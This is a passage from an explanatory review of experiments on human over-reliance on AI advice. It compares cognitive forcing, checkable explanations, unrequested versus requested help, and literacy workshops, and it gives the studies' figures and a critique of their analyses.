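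People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, they got both the ingredient and its replacement right in 11% of decisions, up from 2%, while everyone else went from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be chance. But both groups got much better at picking the ingredient, so the advantage was limited to the harder part of the decision. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly.

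### Forcing with language models

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested similar measures with advice from GPT-4o. They had 400 people answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice that was bad about half the time, and answered again. The control group saw plain advice. The other groups saw a permanent disclaimer urging them to verify the advice, highlighting on words the model was unsure of, or reasoning that implied an answer without stating it.

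The table shows how often people accepted advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer. The last two columns apply those rates to the earlier example of a person who gets 60 out of 100 questions right without advice.

| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Score if the AI gets 80 right | Score if the AI gets 95 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 74 | 83 |
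| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 77 | 86 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 72 | 79 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 74 | 81 |

Answering first evidently didn't protect people by itself, because the control group also answered first and still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Highlighting and implied answers reduced over-reliance. People also seemed to accept less of the right advice, though that could be chance. If the drop is real, both measures would lower scores with a very accurate AI, as the last column shows.

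The disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved how well people distinguished right advice from wrong. But it didn't do so with the beans, and each person answered only two logic questions, so there is little reason to expect much from adding a disclaimer to a chatbot.

In the bean task, under-reliance clearly rose when people had to finish the calculation themselves. They moved at least slightly towards 67% of good advice, down from 91%, and 57% of bad advice, down from 85%. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent almost twice as long on the advice as the control group did.

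People now often review an AI's plan before it carries out a task, which gives designers another point at which to interrupt them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review five plans by GPT-4o and the drafts it wrote from them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group took short quizzes on what the steps assumed. In the canteen task, a quiz question about how many weeks the costing assumes would direct Daniel to the 52. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

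The paper concludes that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. The group that got these questions had the lowest rate of over-reliance, but it was significantly lower only than the "what if" group's rate, not that of the group that got no questions. The experiment therefore shows that questions about assumptions work better than "what if" questions, but not that they work better than no questions. Under-reliance didn't rise significantly in any group.

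A further analysis, which adjusts for differences among participants, makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, people who answered questions about assumptions judged the plans less accurately than people who were asked no questions. But people also did better on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, the reverse of the raw figures. The outcome may have been coded backwards. If so, the adjusted result would be that people who answered questions about assumptions judged the plans more accurately.

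Forcing can also fail completely. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, cites an experiment with 373 people on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI recommendations biased the judgements, and none of the three forcing measures tested reduced that bias. The measures failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Most of these tests involve decisions with right and wrong answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to writing, where interruptions break people's flow. It found that telling people what values an AI may have reduced reliance. But using less of an AI's text isn't necessarily better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes a writing interface designed to encourage reflection, which would target reflective use more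 directly.

### Explanations that people can check

Cognitive forcing adds effort, and the alternative is to make the AI's answers easier to check. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only if it lets the person verify the answer.

In their example, an AI says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user can only trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI highlights its route, the user can check whether it crosses a wall and solve only the mazes where it does. The two together can therefore do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. Many problems in computer science are similarly slow to solve but fast to check. If the highlighted route crosses a wall, however, the check doesn't show whether another route exists.

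Most explanations in experiments don't let people verify the AI's answer. A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list the factors that influenced it most, but people can't tell from the list whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld classified the explanations in 29 tasks from earlier studies. Five allowed verification, and in all five people and AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three people did as well without the explanation, when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public.

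In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested their idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Their maze experiments produced one of those five successes. Across five studies, 731 people chose the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%.

- **Harder mazes.** People over-relied more on medium mazes than on easy ones when they saw only the AI's answer. A highlighted route made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes but reduced over-reliance on hard ones, where it saved the most work.
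- **Harder explanations.** A written route ("left, up, right, up") didn't reduce over-reliance, because people had to trace every word on the maze.
- **Higher pay.** People over-relied less when a correct answer earned more money.

The results fit the earlier calculation for the canteen costing. Highlighting makes an answer easier to check, and a harder maze takes more effort to solve alone. An explanation reduces over-reliance when checking the answer takes much less effort than working alone. This may also be why links to sources helped people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, while its explanations had no clear effect.

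The mazes were unusually well suited to checking, however, because the AI's wrong routes always visibly went through a wall. A chatbot can support a wrong answer with an argument that has no visible flaw, in which case reading the explanation doesn't reveal the error.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reply that an explanation doesn't need to be verifiable to help. Let *R* be the average score of an ideal decision-maker, *X* the details of a case, *Y* the AI's answer and *Z* its explanation. If software computes the explanation from the case and the answer, then

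*R*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Y*)

An AI's explanation of its answer wouldn't help an ideal decision-maker, because it contains no information that wasn't already in the case and the answer. It helps real people only because they haven't used all that information. An explanation can therefore help by drawing their attention to something they missed, even if it doesn't verify anything. For example, a notice that the AI is often unreliable contains no information about the case at hand, but it might prompt a doctor to use something she knows about the patient that the AI doesn't.

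They support this by reanalysing earlier experiments. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10), although random highlights can't help people verify the AI's answer. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, no explanation raised accuracy by more than about 1 point, because people already used most of the available information.

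The random highlights show that an explanation can raise accuracy without being verifiable. This doesn't refute Fok and Weld, whose claim is about a person and an AI together outperforming either one alone. The AI in the hotel study was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them accept more of its answers would have raised their scores. With a less accurate AI, such explanations would do harm by leading people to accept more mistakes, whereas a highlighted route helps people reject mistakes as well as accept correct answers.

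### Offering help or waiting to be asked

Designers also have to decide whether the AI should offer help or wait for a request. *Humans Over-rely On Help From Artificial Intelligence In Problem-Solving* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using word-association puzzles. A typical puzzle asks for a word that goes with *cottage*, *Swiss* and *cake*, and the answer is *cheese*. People answered the puzzles, either requested help or received it unasked, and then answered the same puzzles again.

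People who received help without asking for it changed more answers and ended up with more correct ones, but they were also more likely to abandon a correct first answer. Unrequested help seems to have raised RAIR (switching to correct advice) and lowered RSR (holding firm against wrong advice).

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy. If the person who gets 60 of 100 questions right uses an AI that gets 80 right, and their errors are independent, raising her RAIR by .10 gains 3.2 correct answers and lowering her RSR by .10 loses 1.2. If the AI gets only 40 right, the same changes gain 1.6 and lose 3.6. Unrequested help is therefore suitable when the AI is accurate and the person needs the answer now.

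Goutier and colleagues measured only assisted performance. Someone trying to learn has a different reason to prefer help on request. In their puzzle study, which put a price on help, Wu and colleagues found tentative evidence that people improve more if they work alone for longer before asking.

### Warnings, texts and workshops

Training should in principle work with any AI product, because people keep what they have learned when they switch products. Most evaluations of training ask people about their knowledge or attitudes, but a few have measured their behavior.

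*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment with high school seniors. Some, chosen at random, read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly, while the rest formed a control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary, students who had read the text ignored more of the correct recommendations, so it may have left them worse off.

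Urging people to be sceptical doesn't seem to work any better. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with an AI whose advice got worse as the experiment went on. The people they urged to distrust the AI performed no better and tended to perform worse. People who take a general warning seriously may reject good advice as well as bad.

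Practice may be more useful than information. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave students aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop. The students learned how language models work and fail. They also predicted whether a prompt would get a good reply, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

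| | Workshop (76 students) | No workshop (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with missing information | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for complete prompts could easily be due to chance, so the workshop seems to have made students more selective, not just more suspicious. Rewriting a prompt isn't always wise, though. Students without the workshop scored lower when they replaced a complete prompt than when they used it, apparently because their own prompts left out something the chatbot needed.

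The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would give because the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable and excluded 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. Better science students could explain part of the difference. The workshop also didn't teach students to verify facts with other sources, so its success with prompts doesn't contradict the finding that the text didn't stop students from accepting wrong answers. Students had the chatbot throughout the test, so the results don't show whether they learned any more science.

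### Learning from the checks themselves

Measures that reduce over-reliance don't necessarily help people learn. *Verification Learning Theory* (Christoph Trattner, October 2026) cites three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, they learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. Answering first is a standard form of cognitive forcing, so designers can't assume that forcing also improves how well people perform without AI.

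Trattner proposes that people learn mainly from the checks they attempt, including failed ones, as long as a correct explanation from another source follows. Suppose someone has to judge the claim that a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise, and the only evidence is a trial with trained athletes. An assistant correctly says the evidence is insufficient. She can copy that answer if she only has to give a verdict, but to say which change to the trial would change the verdict, she has to notice that the trial studied the wrong people.

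In the strict form of the theory, a check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it. An assistant that is always right may therefore teach people less than one they know to be fallible, because they check it less. The theory makes seven predictions about how well people judge new claims months later without the assistant. The most distinctive are a pair:

- If people can copy the verdict, telling them that the assistant sometimes errs will help them learn, even if it never does err.
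- If the task already requires a check, telling them this will make no difference.

Nobody has tested these predictions. Trattner ran simulations, but they show only what follows from the theory's assumptions. In the middle of the simulated range, tasks that required a check raised later accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, an assistant that actually made errors raised it by 3.6, and saying that it made errors raised it by 2.4.

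A rival theory is that doubt makes people check more thoroughly as well as more often. If so, a warning should help even when the task requires a check. This theory will be hard to rule out because an experiment would need to be very precise to detect the effect. When Trattner let doubt double what people learned from each check and explanation, the warning added only 0.9 points in tasks that required a check.

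Such tasks are also difficult to use in a class because an ordinary chatbot will answer the follow-up question too, whereas the assistant in the theory gives only a verdict. If a teacher asked Daniel what would have to change about the canteen for his yearly saving to fall by half, he could paste the question into the chatbot as easily as he pasted the assignment. He would have to check the costing only if he had to answer without the chatbot, for example aloud in front of the class.
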